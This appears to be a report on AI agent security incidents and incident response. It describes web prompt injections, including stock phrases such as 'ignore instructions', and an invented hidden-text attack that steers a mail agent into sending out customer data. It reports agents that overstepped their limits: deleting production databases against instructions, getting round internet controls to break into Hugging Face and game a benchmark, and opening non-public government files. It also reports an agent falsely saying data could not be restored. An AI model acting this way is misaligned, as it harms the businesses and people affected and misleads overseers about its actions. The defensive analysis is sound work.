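Some malware contacts a language model while it runs. PROMPTSPY is an Android backdoor, a program that gives an attacker hidden access to a phone. According to Larsen, it uses Google's Gemini to interpret the state of the phone and then simulates touches on the screen. A mail agent runs in a similar loop. Malware with a fixed list of taps may fail when a phone has a different menu, whereas a model can adapt. Google sees PROMPTSPY as a sign that attackers are moving toward autonomous operations, but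 also reports that they still use AI as a fast research assistant.

Larsen also reports the first case in which Google found criminals using a zero-day exploit that it believes they developed with help from AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that has no fix yet. Google's belief is uncertain because investigators who have only the finished code must infer from its style how someone wrote it, and a person can imitate or edit that style. Google also found that suspected Russian groups used AI to fill their malware with decoy code, which makes the malware harder for scanners to recognise. That finding probably depends on similar reasoning.

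### Hostile instructions on the open web

All of these are single cases. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a more systematic search of the public web for indirect prompt injections. The search used Common Crawl, an archive that takes a monthly snapshot of two to three billion web pages.

The main difficulty was that most text that looks like a prompt injection comes from articles about prompt injection. Google therefore first searched for common phrases, such as variations on "ignore instructions" and "if you are an AI". It then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

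Much of what remained was not malicious. Some website owners had hidden instructions, as a joke, for an AI assistant to change its tone. Others gave assistants useful context for a summary, tried to get their business recommended above competitors, or told AI agents to stay away. One site sent agents to a page that never finished loading, apparently to waste their resources.

In the malicious category, Google found a few attempts to steal data and several pages with commands to delete the files on a user's machine. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques researchers published in 2025.

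Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the number of pages, so nobody outside Google can calculate what share of all web pages carries a malicious injection. Common Crawl's snapshots also vary in size, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for this. The figure is therefore evidence of growth over three months, from a level that could be very low.

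The finding of low sophistication also depends partly on the method. Google first searched for well-known phrases, so it could have missed attackers who used other wording. The EchoLeak email, for example, was worded as a normal business request, and a web page written in the same way could have gone unnoticed. The archive also omits most social media and any page behind a login. A site that shows its instructions only to AI agents, as the researchers' site did in the attack on Claude's web-fetch tool, might give Common Crawl a harmless page. Google acknowledges that it may have missed uncommon wording and that social media requires a separate study.

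The security firm Forcepoint also looked for injections on the web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two investigations and reports that neither found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Google had also found an elaborate search-marketing prompt that seemed to come from an automated product. This kind of copying could make injections more common without improving them.

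Both investigations counted injections, not how many people they harmed. An injection on a web page causes harm only if an agent reads the page, follows the injected text and has a tool that can do damage. Google's scan checked only whether the text was present.

### What the incident lists count

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks and regular round-ups of AI security cases. Its round-up for the first quarter of 2026 covers 1 January to 11 April, and OWASP (2026) describes it as a selection of major incidents, not an exhaustive report.

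SC Media's article on that round-up discusses three entries: the Mexican breach, the Mercor breach and a weakness called "Double Agent" in Google's Vertex AI platform. The attackers in the Mexican case used AI as a tool, while the Mercor breach came through a compromised software library. Researchers discovered "Double Agent" when they found that an agent with excessive default permissions could obtain credentials and reach other parts of a customer's cloud. None of the three involved a criminal hijacking a company's agent with hidden text.

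The next round-up contains six cases from April to June, and OWASP states that it covers both incidents and technical disclosures. Because the editors choose the cases, a change in their number between quarters would be weak evidence of a change in attackers' activity. The round-ups are more useful for identifying the weaknesses that let attackers in. According to SC Media, many of the risks in the first-quarter edition came from poor configuration, excessive permissions and design flaws.

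OWASP also assembled a much larger collection for its 2026 list of the ten greatest risks in applications built on language models. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP took 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them (86%) contained enough detail to classify. OWASP combined these data with a vote among practitioners, which counted for three-quarters of the result.

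Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on the number of records alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives OWASP's explanation that security teams work hard against injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti, which sells security software, goes further and says the low count means the defences are working.

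That may be partly right, but the count can't establish it. The number would also be low if few criminals had tried prompt injection, or if many had succeeded without anyone noticing. A simpler explanation is that OWASP refers to "real-world AI security incidents", while a vulnerability database mostly records vulnerabilities, and only those that somebody registered. Anthropic, Google and GitHub all paid for reports of Guan's attack but assigned no CVE, so a collection built from CVE records would have missed it.

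### Why nobody can calculate a rate

We don't know how often attackers succeed against agents, because no count is available of either successful attacks or occasions on which an attack could have happened.

Public records of attacks favour those that are easy to notice and those on open-source software, where outsiders can inspect the code and its history. People noticed the Nx attack quickly, partly because the malware published the data it stole in thousands of public repositories with almost identical names. The person who attacked Amazon Q claimed to be making a point in public. By contrast, a thief who used a hidden instruction to copy an executive's mail would have good reason to stay quiet, and the victim might see only a normal answer from the assistant.

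A company that detects an attack may have no duty to tell the public. Data-breach laws often require companies to give notice when personal information leaks, but the notice need not say that an AI agent was involved. If a vendor fixes a flaw in a hosted agent on its own servers, customers may never learn of it.

The number of opportunities for attack is just as uncertain. If investigators confirmed 50 hijacked agents in a year, the rate would be one in 20,000 if there were a million agent sessions, but one in 200 million if there were ten billion. A vendor could count the sessions on its own product, but no public total covers the whole industry. Sessions also differ greatly in risk. An agent that spends an hour reading a stranger's web pages with access to a company's mail is far more exposed than one that tidies a single file.

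## Incidents in which the agent overstepped without an attacker

Agents sometimes delete data or enter systems without permission while working on harmless tasks, and even a complete count of attacks would leave these cases out. Customers have reported such actions by products they were using. In 2026, AI laboratories also disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. The laboratories' cases had a wider reach, but they are weaker evidence about the agents that customers use, because they happened in tests, often with unreleased models and weaker safeguards.

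### Two deleted databases

Replit sells a service in which an agent builds software from a plain-English description. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025 and posted about his progress. More than a week into the trial, the agent deleted the project's production database, which held the live application's data. Lemkin said he had told it to change nothing without his permission, and that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it.

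Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could discuss a plan without changing anything. Separating the databases protects the live data whatever the model produces, whereas Lemkin's instruction was only text in the agent's prompt, which a model may fail to follow.

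PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Kamel (2026), in *Claude-Powered AI Coding Tool Wipes Entire Company Database In Nine Seconds*, reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it hit a credential problem. Instead of asking for help, it sent a command to Railway, the company's cloud provider, that deleted the production database. The backups were on the same storage volumes, so the command deleted those too. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, some rental firms then could not find bookings for customers arriving to collect cars.

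Reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Kamel writes that the outage lasted about 30 hours, that PocketOS rebuilt records from payment histories and emails, and that recent data was permanently lost. According to Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*, the company recovered its data two days later. Kamel relied on an earlier report by Tom's Hardware, which may predate the recovery.

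PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed both the agent and how the cloud service, Railway, was set up. The headline of Baba Aissa (2026), *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), indicates that many people online blamed Crane instead. Several things had to go wrong together: the agent guessed, it had access to a credential that worked on live data, Railway deleted the data without asking for confirmation, and the backups were in the same place as the originals. A hurried employee with the same credential could have done the same damage.

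When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "guessed instead of verifying". This reply is poor evidence of the cause, although news reports treated it as a confession. A model generates such a reply afterwards, from the conversation so far, in answer to a question that already implies fault. The Replit agent's false claim about recovery shows that an agent's account of its own actions can be wrong on a point that matters to the victim.

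### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for developers. An intruder broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and the company announced this on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The next day, OpenAI (2026) publicly described the event as a security incident during a model evaluation.

OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced their safeguards. The agents were not a customer product. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause of the incident was a research model that only OpenAI staff could use. The agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, and entered parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

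At OpenAI's request, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Accounts of the agents' aim differ. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark on which OpenAI was testing them. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. On either account, the agents broke into Hugging Face to do well on a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but his company still had to deal with the break-in.

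OpenAI could have intervened earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had appeared in the company's research environment more than two months before. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models did not pursue the goals their developers intended) as of security.

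Outsiders have checked only part of this history. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Their 91-page analysis is good evidence of how the agents worked together that week, but the public depends on OpenAI's own 37-page report to learn about the warnings missed in the preceding months.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. CyberScoop reports that the company has introduced measures to stop agents from organising complex attacks on their own.

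### Breaches during tests at Anthropic and Google

On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry for Python software, which ran on 15 systems. The tests dated back to April, at least three months before the disclosure.

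Anthropic said it had configured the tests wrongly. The people who set up a security test tell a model to attack a target, so they bear much of the responsibility if the target turns out to belong to a real company. These breaches therefore differ from the PocketOS deletion, where nobody had asked the agent to destroy anything.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

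Much less is known about a similar case at Google. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian-language news site bzh.life, mentions that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's tests went back to April. The report is weak evidence for any detail because it is brief and second-hand.

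### Files on an Australian government portal

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its records for other cases and found one from 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia, and the agent opened non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

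Again, the agent was not a customer product. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI describing the task as an internal evaluation, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. But the task was ordinary web research, which customers also ask agents to do. In that respect, the case is closer to everyday use than the tests in which laboratories asked models to attack something.

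The harm seems to have been small. The agent read aggregate health statistics, internal file names and parts of the portal's program files, and it saved a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said that the agent's contacts with three other Australian websites appeared entirely normal. However, Information Age later reported in a timeline that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

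OpenAI was criticised more for how it disclosed the intrusion than for the damage. The government's systems did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, but the company did not tell the government until 10 September. It said it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts". Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the notice arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

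OpenAI sent the notice to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check and confirmed the flaw in the portal on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach.

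The portal ran on an outdated system, and the minister responsible for it asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government site. Parliament held a hearing on 6 October, and on 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review.

### Why security reporting suits these cases poorly

The public learned of these incidents at very different speeds:

| Case | Status of the agent | First to tell the public | Time from event to announcement |
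|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Customer product | The customer | A few days at most |
| PocketOS | Customer product | The customer | One or two days |
| Hugging Face | Under internal evaluation | Hugging Face | Three days; eight for OpenAI's role |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | Under evaluation | Anthropic | At least three months for the earliest |
| Medicare portal | Under internal evaluation | The Australian government | Fourteen weeks |

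Lemkin and Crane could see immediately that their data was gone, and Hugging Face detected its intruder. Nobody noticed anything wrong at the Medicare portal, so the incident went undiscovered until OpenAI searched its records.

Security monitoring mostly looks for people or programs that should not be there. At PocketOS, the deletion command came from a tool the company had chosen to use, with a credential that worked. In a log, it could look the same as a deletion a developer had intended. Monitoring is more useful when another company's agent breaks in, because that agent is an intruder like any other. Even so, OpenAI did not connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own test until four days after Hugging Face announced it.

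There may also be no broken code to report. The Medicare portal did have an ordinary flaw. In its email, OpenAI called the flaw a "security vulnerability" and said that one of its models had already used it, but the email arrived in an inbox for tip-offs, and staff treated it as one by first checking whether the flaw was real. Repairing the portal protects that portal, but doesn't stop an agent from looking for a way around a refusal. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes the violation of an implicit security policy, and might be broad enough to cover such behaviour. However, a CVE entry for an unreleased model would give other organisations nothing to update.

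The Medicare case appears in the AI Incident Database, but the database relies on published reports, so it can't include incidents that companies have kept secret.

Bug bounties depend on outsiders who find a flaw and can show it to the vendor. Nobody outside OpenAI could have tested its internal model or read the records of its runs, and METR and Redwood saw the records only because the company invited them. Customers can report what a product did, but reproducing it is difficult. Lemkin would have had to set up another database and see whether the agent deleted that one too.

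According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, companies could decide for themselves whether to publish incidents like this one, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report them. HeadTopics reports that the agent had broken no current law, and that the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

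The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led Australia's review of what companies should have to report. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* lists AI-driven cyber incidents, vulnerabilities that AI finds, and AI safety incidents related to cybersecurity as separate matters for reporting. The Medicare case arguably fits all three. The review recommended mandatory reporting within a set time, and companies that report promptly may receive some protection from penalties. But the review itself created no duty to report and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

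Legislators will have to decide how serious an unauthorised action must be before a company has to report it. A duty to report only proven harm might not have covered the Medicare case, in which the agent took no patient data. A duty to report every action outside an agent's permissions could produce more reports than a regulator could read, since OpenAI's search alone covered billions of runs.

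## How response teams triage an agent incident

Before a company can report an agent incident, its staff have to find out what the agent did and stop it from happening again. Security teams already have procedures for this, called incident response. Most of the steps also work for agents, but they are complicated by the fact that the same input may not reproduce the behaviour, the model may change during the investigation, and the agent acts under a real user's identity.

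In an invented example, a sales manager at a wholesaler asks her mail agent at nine on a Monday morning to deal with the weekend's messages. One is from a stranger who claims to work for a freight company. At 9:12 the agent emails a spreadsheet with the names, addresses and account balances of 2,300 customers to an address outside the company. The mail system flags the attachment, and a security analyst opens the alert at 11:00.

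### The guidance and the evidence behind it

The standard US reference for incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes how Revision 3 of the NIST publication, released in 2025, replaced a fixed sequence of steps with six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. CoSAI, a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, applies these functions to AI systems, including agents.

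OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff without deep knowledge of generative AI. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has published a framework for extending a company's existing response system to AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led work on an AI playbook, published in January 2025, that mainly covers how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents.

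All of this is advice, and there is much less evidence of what teams do in practice or how well it works. Microsoft has described some of its own practice but without giving figures on the results. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis "nascent" in AI safety.

Collections of past cases give response teams only a little help with triage. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events and labels each by cause, mechanism and outcome. Generative AI agents acted in 336 of these events, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. The rest include many demonstrations by researchers, so the percentage doesn't estimate the risk of using an agent. The labels also don't measure how well anyone responded.

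### Confirming the event

In an agent incident, the response team can't rely on replaying the attack. Microsoft's security staff warn in a blog post that a model may respond differently to the same prompt the next day.

The analyst should confirm what the agent did before trying to reproduce it. If the agent may have emailed out a spreadsheet, for example, the mail server's log shows whether it was sent, when, and to which address. The agent may behave correctly when given the same messages again, even if it sent the file the first time.

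Reproduction matters more when an outsider reports a flaw that may never have been exploited. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024), Andrew Paverd of Microsoft explains that his colleagues first try to reproduce a reported flaw, and that engineers begin work on a fix while the team is still assessing its severity. Starting with reproduction makes sense for a report, which could be mistaken, but a team handling a live incident can't wait until it has reproduced the problem.

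Many agent incidents produce no clear alert. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* (2026) quotes a warning that prompt abuse can leave "little or no obvious trace". According to Microsoft, companies that don't monitor their AI systems for unusual output may first hear of an incident from customers or social media.

### Deciding what kind of event it is

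The team then has to decide whether the incident is a security, safety or abuse matter. In a security case, someone has broken or tried to break a security rule. In a safety case, the agent has caused harm without an attacker, and in an abuse case, someone has misused a feature that works as designed. The answer affects whether the security team, the AI engineers or the staff who handle misuse should lead.

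At 11:15 the wholesaler's team doesn't know whether the stranger's message contained hidden instructions or the agent misread an honest request and attached the wrong file. For now, the team can classify the event by its effect. Customer data has left the company, so the security team takes charge and can hand over the case later.

Published categories do not settle how to classify the example, which could fit any of three entries in CoSAI's detailed list: data leakage, indirect prompt injection and "rogue agentic AI". The shorter list in its executive summary has no entry for prompt injection, although "adversarial evasion" comes close. OWASP's guide has a chapter on distinguishing AI incidents from cyber incidents, with criteria for each layer of an AI system.

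Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends adding categories for AI because harms such as dangerous instructions don't fit the traditional ones of confidentiality, integrity and availability. It also acknowledges that more categories make triage harder and can confuse untrained staff. The extra categories matter more for harmful text than for a stolen customer file, which is a breach of confidentiality under any scheme.

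One person should have authority over the response. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and an AI engineer carries it out. Legal staff are accountable for what the company tells outsiders. Microsoft adds that the commander doesn't have to be the most technically expert responder.

The company that uses an agent must also work with the company that makes it. CoSAI expects providers to secure the model and its infrastructure, and customers to control the application and detect incidents. The wholesaler can read its own mail logs but probably can't see the full prompt or the model's internal reasoning. It should therefore contact the vendor's security team through a closely monitored channel, unlike the inbox where OpenAI sent its notice about the Medicare portal.

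### Preserving the evidence

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what investigators need, in three groups:

- Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it. In the example, they would include the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request, the messages the agent retrieved, any reasoning the model wrote before acting, and its tool calls.
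- System information identifies the exact version of the model, its settings and any recent changes to the product. Investigators may also need access to the system itself to reconstruct the event.
- Tool information covers what each tool could do, what the agent tried to do with it, and whose credentials gave the agent access.

CoSAI's similar list of useful log fields includes a session identifier, which lets investigators connect a conversation with events on other systems. CoSAI also stresses keeping the model's raw output, because the model may never produce exactly the same text again.

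Microsoft (2026) published a playbook in June for investigating its Copilot and Azure AI services. The playbook draws on logs of who started an interaction, when, and which resources were involved. Investigators can build a timeline from these logs, but they would need the text the model processed to establish why the agent chose a particular spreadsheet.

The model's written reasoning can help explain that choice. Because the model wrote it before acting, it is better evidence than the explanation the PocketOS agent gave after deleting the database. However, Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrived at its action.

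Some of this evidence may disappear quickly. A vendor can update a hosted model overnight, so Tuesday's tests could run on a different version from the one that sent the file. The wholesaler should ask the vendor on Monday which version was running and whether it can be kept available. It should also ask the vendor to pause any automatic log deletion.

Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store no data by default. Such an agreement protects the customer's privacy, but after an incident it could mean that nobody has the prompt. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard retention period that developers can extend when an investigation requires it, and longer storage for agents with riskier tools. Companies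 would have to adopt these measures voluntarily where no law requires them.

Guidance differs on whether to save evidence before stopping the agent. CoSAI advises taking forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft puts containment before investigation and runs the two in parallel. Many ways of stopping an agent don't destroy evidence, which reduces the conflict. For example, turning off the agent's ability to send mail leaves its logs intact, so the team should do that at once. But clearing the agent's memory, which CoSAI lists as a containment step, could erase the attacker's instruction, so the team should copy the memory first.

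### Finding the source of the instruction

Investigators of an agent incident may be looking for a sentence in the agent's prompt, rather than the stolen password or malicious program they would look for after a conventional break-in. If an agent has sent out a file, they can start from the tool call that sent it and work backwards through everything in the prompt at that moment. The source may look harmless. For example, a scenario from Microsoft (2026) begins with a finance analyst who receives what seems to be a normal link to a trusted news site.

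Suppose the wholesaler's team finds a line of white text on a white background in the freight message, instructing any assistant that reads it to send the current customer list to the "dispatch desk". The team also finds that the agent has saved the attacker's address in its memory as a freight partner, so deleting the message would leave part of the attack in place. CoSAI's procedure for memory attacks includes taking a snapshot, comparing suspicious entries with earlier, harmless ones, and then removing or relabelling the suspicious entries.

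Hidden text in a message makes an attack likely but doesn't prove that the text caused the agent to send the file. To test this, the team can run the same task repeatedly in a copy of the mailbox with a dummy sending tool, both with and without the message. If the agent sends the file in seven of twenty runs with the message and in none of twenty without it, the message is very probably the cause. A split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if the message made no difference. The result applies only to the version and settings the team tested.

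The search may find no hostile text. Ezell and colleagues group the possible causes into system factors, such as poor training or a faulty filter; contextual factors, such as a vague request or a malicious message; and "cognitive errors", such as overlooking important information. They use the last term for observable mistakes and don't claim that an agent has a human-like mind. One incident can have causes in all three groups. At the wholesaler, the hidden text was a contextual factor, and the harness's failure to stop a customer file from going to a new address was a system factor.

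Ezell and colleagues applied their method to EchoLeak but could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. They also lacked details of the filters' design. They said investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and a history of changes to Copilot's defences to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

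### Establishing what the agent could reach

The team now needs to list what the agent opened and what it could have opened. In the example, the tool logs show that the agent read 34 messages, and that it opened two files and sent one of them. Its permissions also covered the manager's whole mailbox and a shared sales folder with several thousand files.

The team can use the shorter list to identify whose data leaked, and the longer one to judge how much damage a second attempt could do. If the logs are incomplete, the longer list also serves as the working estimate of the leak. The team should also check whether the messages and files the agent opened contained passwords or access keys, which could spread the damage to systems the agent itself couldn't enter.

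The agent's use of a real person's identity complicates both lists. The company's file server may record every action under the manager's name, whether she or the agent took it. Investigators can separate the two by matching the server's log with the agent's tool calls, if both have accurate timestamps. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording how an agent obtained access, including whether it used the user's credentials, the developer's or its own account.

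The difficulty arises because the common standards for logging in to services, according to the Frontier Model Forum, assume software with predictable behaviour and a single identity, either a person or a fixed machine account. An agent that chooses its own actions on someone's behalf fits neither assumption well. The manager may also be suspected of an action she never saw, so the team should establish early whether she or the agent sent the file.

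### Containment

Microsoft recommends that a company be able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without knowing the cause. For agents, CoSAI suggests disabling tools, strengthening authorisation and reducing permissions. The main choices involve different compromises:

| Measure | Likely speed | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
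| Revoke the agent's access tokens | Minutes | Access through those tokens | Other users' agents, which may read the same message |
| Disable the sending tool | Minutes, if the product has a switch | Mail sent by the agent | Other ways out, such as calendar events or web requests |
| Require approval for each message | Minutes to hours | Messages the user recognises as wrong | Messages the user approves without reading |
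| Withdraw the agent | Minutes for one company, perhaps longer for a vendor | All the agent's actions | No data route, but users lose the service |

None of these measures retrieves the spreadsheet. If an attacker may have copied the tokens, revoking them is usually the best first step, because a leaked token can keep working after it is removed from public view, as in the Nx attack. Changing the manager's password might not help, since an agent's token can remain valid after a password change.

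The approval option keeps the agent useful, but its protection depends on the user's attention. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through such requests, which creates an illusion of oversight. Approval probably works better for rare actions, such as sending an attachment to a new address, than for every message.

In CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection, the response depends on where the injected text came from. The playbook calls for suspending the session if the user typed the text, and for taking the agent offline if it came from the agent's configuration. If the text was in retrieved content, the playbook calls only for filtering or re-ranking that content and alerting the security team. That could be enough if the agent has only read the text. At the wholesaler, where the agent has already sent a file, the team also needs the measures CoSAI lists elsewhere for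 agents.

The wholesaler therefore disables sending for all its mail agents at 11:25 and revokes the token of the manager's agent. It then copies that agent's memory, removes the false freight contact and searches other employees' mailboxes for the same message. If the team had stopped only the manager's agent, a colleague's agent might have sent another file that afternoon.

### Repair

Microsoft says it repairs AI systems in three stages. In the first hour, its staff block known bad inputs and restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related patterns and extend the protections to cover them. Over the following days or weeks, they work on the underlying cause, for example by changing a model or its classifiers. Microsoft is describing its own practice, which is better evidence than a recommendation, but outsiders can't check how consistently it follows these stages.

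The stages seem to suit a chatbot that produces harmful text thousands of times, because a faster response prevents more harm. An agent can do all its damage with one tool call, so permissions set in advance may matter more than a fast response.

A filter is usually the quickest fix. Within minutes, the wholesaler could block the freight company's address and any message containing the same hidden sentence. An attacker could get around both blocks by changing the address and rewording the text. Microsoft accepts that block lists are not a permanent solution and calls classifiers and systemic changes "the durable answer". That may overrate classifiers, since EchoLeak and ReLeak both got past the ones in Microsoft's own product. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone.

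A permission change can be almost as quick and closes more routes. The wholesaler could let the agent send attachments only to existing customers and suppliers, and have the manager send files to new contacts herself, though this rule fails if an attacker controls a supplier's mailbox.

Redesign takes longer because the vendor has to change the product. The harness could, for example, accept a recipient's address only from the user or the company's address book, and never from a message the agent has read. CaMeL applies this principle by tracking where data came from. The Frontier Model Forum notes that CaMeL's security rules give firm guarantees, whereas a classifier only improves the odds. Those guarantees cover only the rules someone has written.

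Retraining is the slowest choice, and normally only the model's developer can do it. It could protect every customer at once against more than one wording of an attack, but it can't guarantee that the next hidden instruction will fail. CoSAI also lists returning to an earlier, safe version of a model as a repair. This is faster than retraining and makes sense if the problem began with an update, but it would do little against an attack that also worked on the old version.

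The team also has to check that the repair works, which is much easier for some repairs than others. Ordinary software enforces a rule that restricts recipients, so a few tests can confirm that it blocks the attacker's address. A change to the model requires many more tests, because an attack that still had a 3% chance of success would have about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row. Even if every attempt failed, the result would apply only to the wording tested.

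Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage, with testing under varied conditions and clear criteria for ending it. CoSAI advises holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident, focused on weaknesses in the system rather than blame. One question for the wholesaler's review is why a mail agent could open the full customer list.

### Duties to notify

Several laws may require a company to report an agent incident, depending on the company and the event. Data-protection law is the most likely to cover the wholesaler. CoSAI notes that leaks of personal data through AI systems can trigger the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and US state breach laws, and that companies need legal advice to sort out the overlapping rules.

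| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the personal data | A breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |
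| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | Usually 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for the most urgent cases |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

If the wholesaler operates in the EU and became aware of the leak at 11:00 on Monday, it has until 11:00 on Thursday to notify the data-protection authority. It can send an incomplete report and add details later. It must also tell the customers if the leak puts them at high risk, which could depend on whether the account balances would help a fraudster.

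The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, and they cover the agent's manufacturer, not the wholesaler. The manufacturer must give its first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware that a vulnerability is being exploited, so a prompt report from the wholesaler could start that period. After the early notices, the manufacturer must submit a final report within 14 days of having a fix for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notice for a severe incident. A researcher's demonstration alone doesn't count as active exploitation, so EchoLeak would probably not have triggered the duty to report an exploited vulnerability. The Act covers products and the remote processing they depend on, which may leave out an agent that a company offers purely as an online service.

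Article 73 of the AI Act requires incident reports for high-risk systems, so it does not cover most mail agents, which are not high-risk under the Act. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, expected the reporting duty to take effect in practice in 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has since moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then. The Cloud Security Alliance also says that two other EU laws, NIS2 for essential services and DORA for finance, may already require a report if an AI incident disrupts the services or systems they cover.

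Under separate rules in the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents involving them. Under a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, these companies would describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not yet explained how to do this analysis or what information to use.

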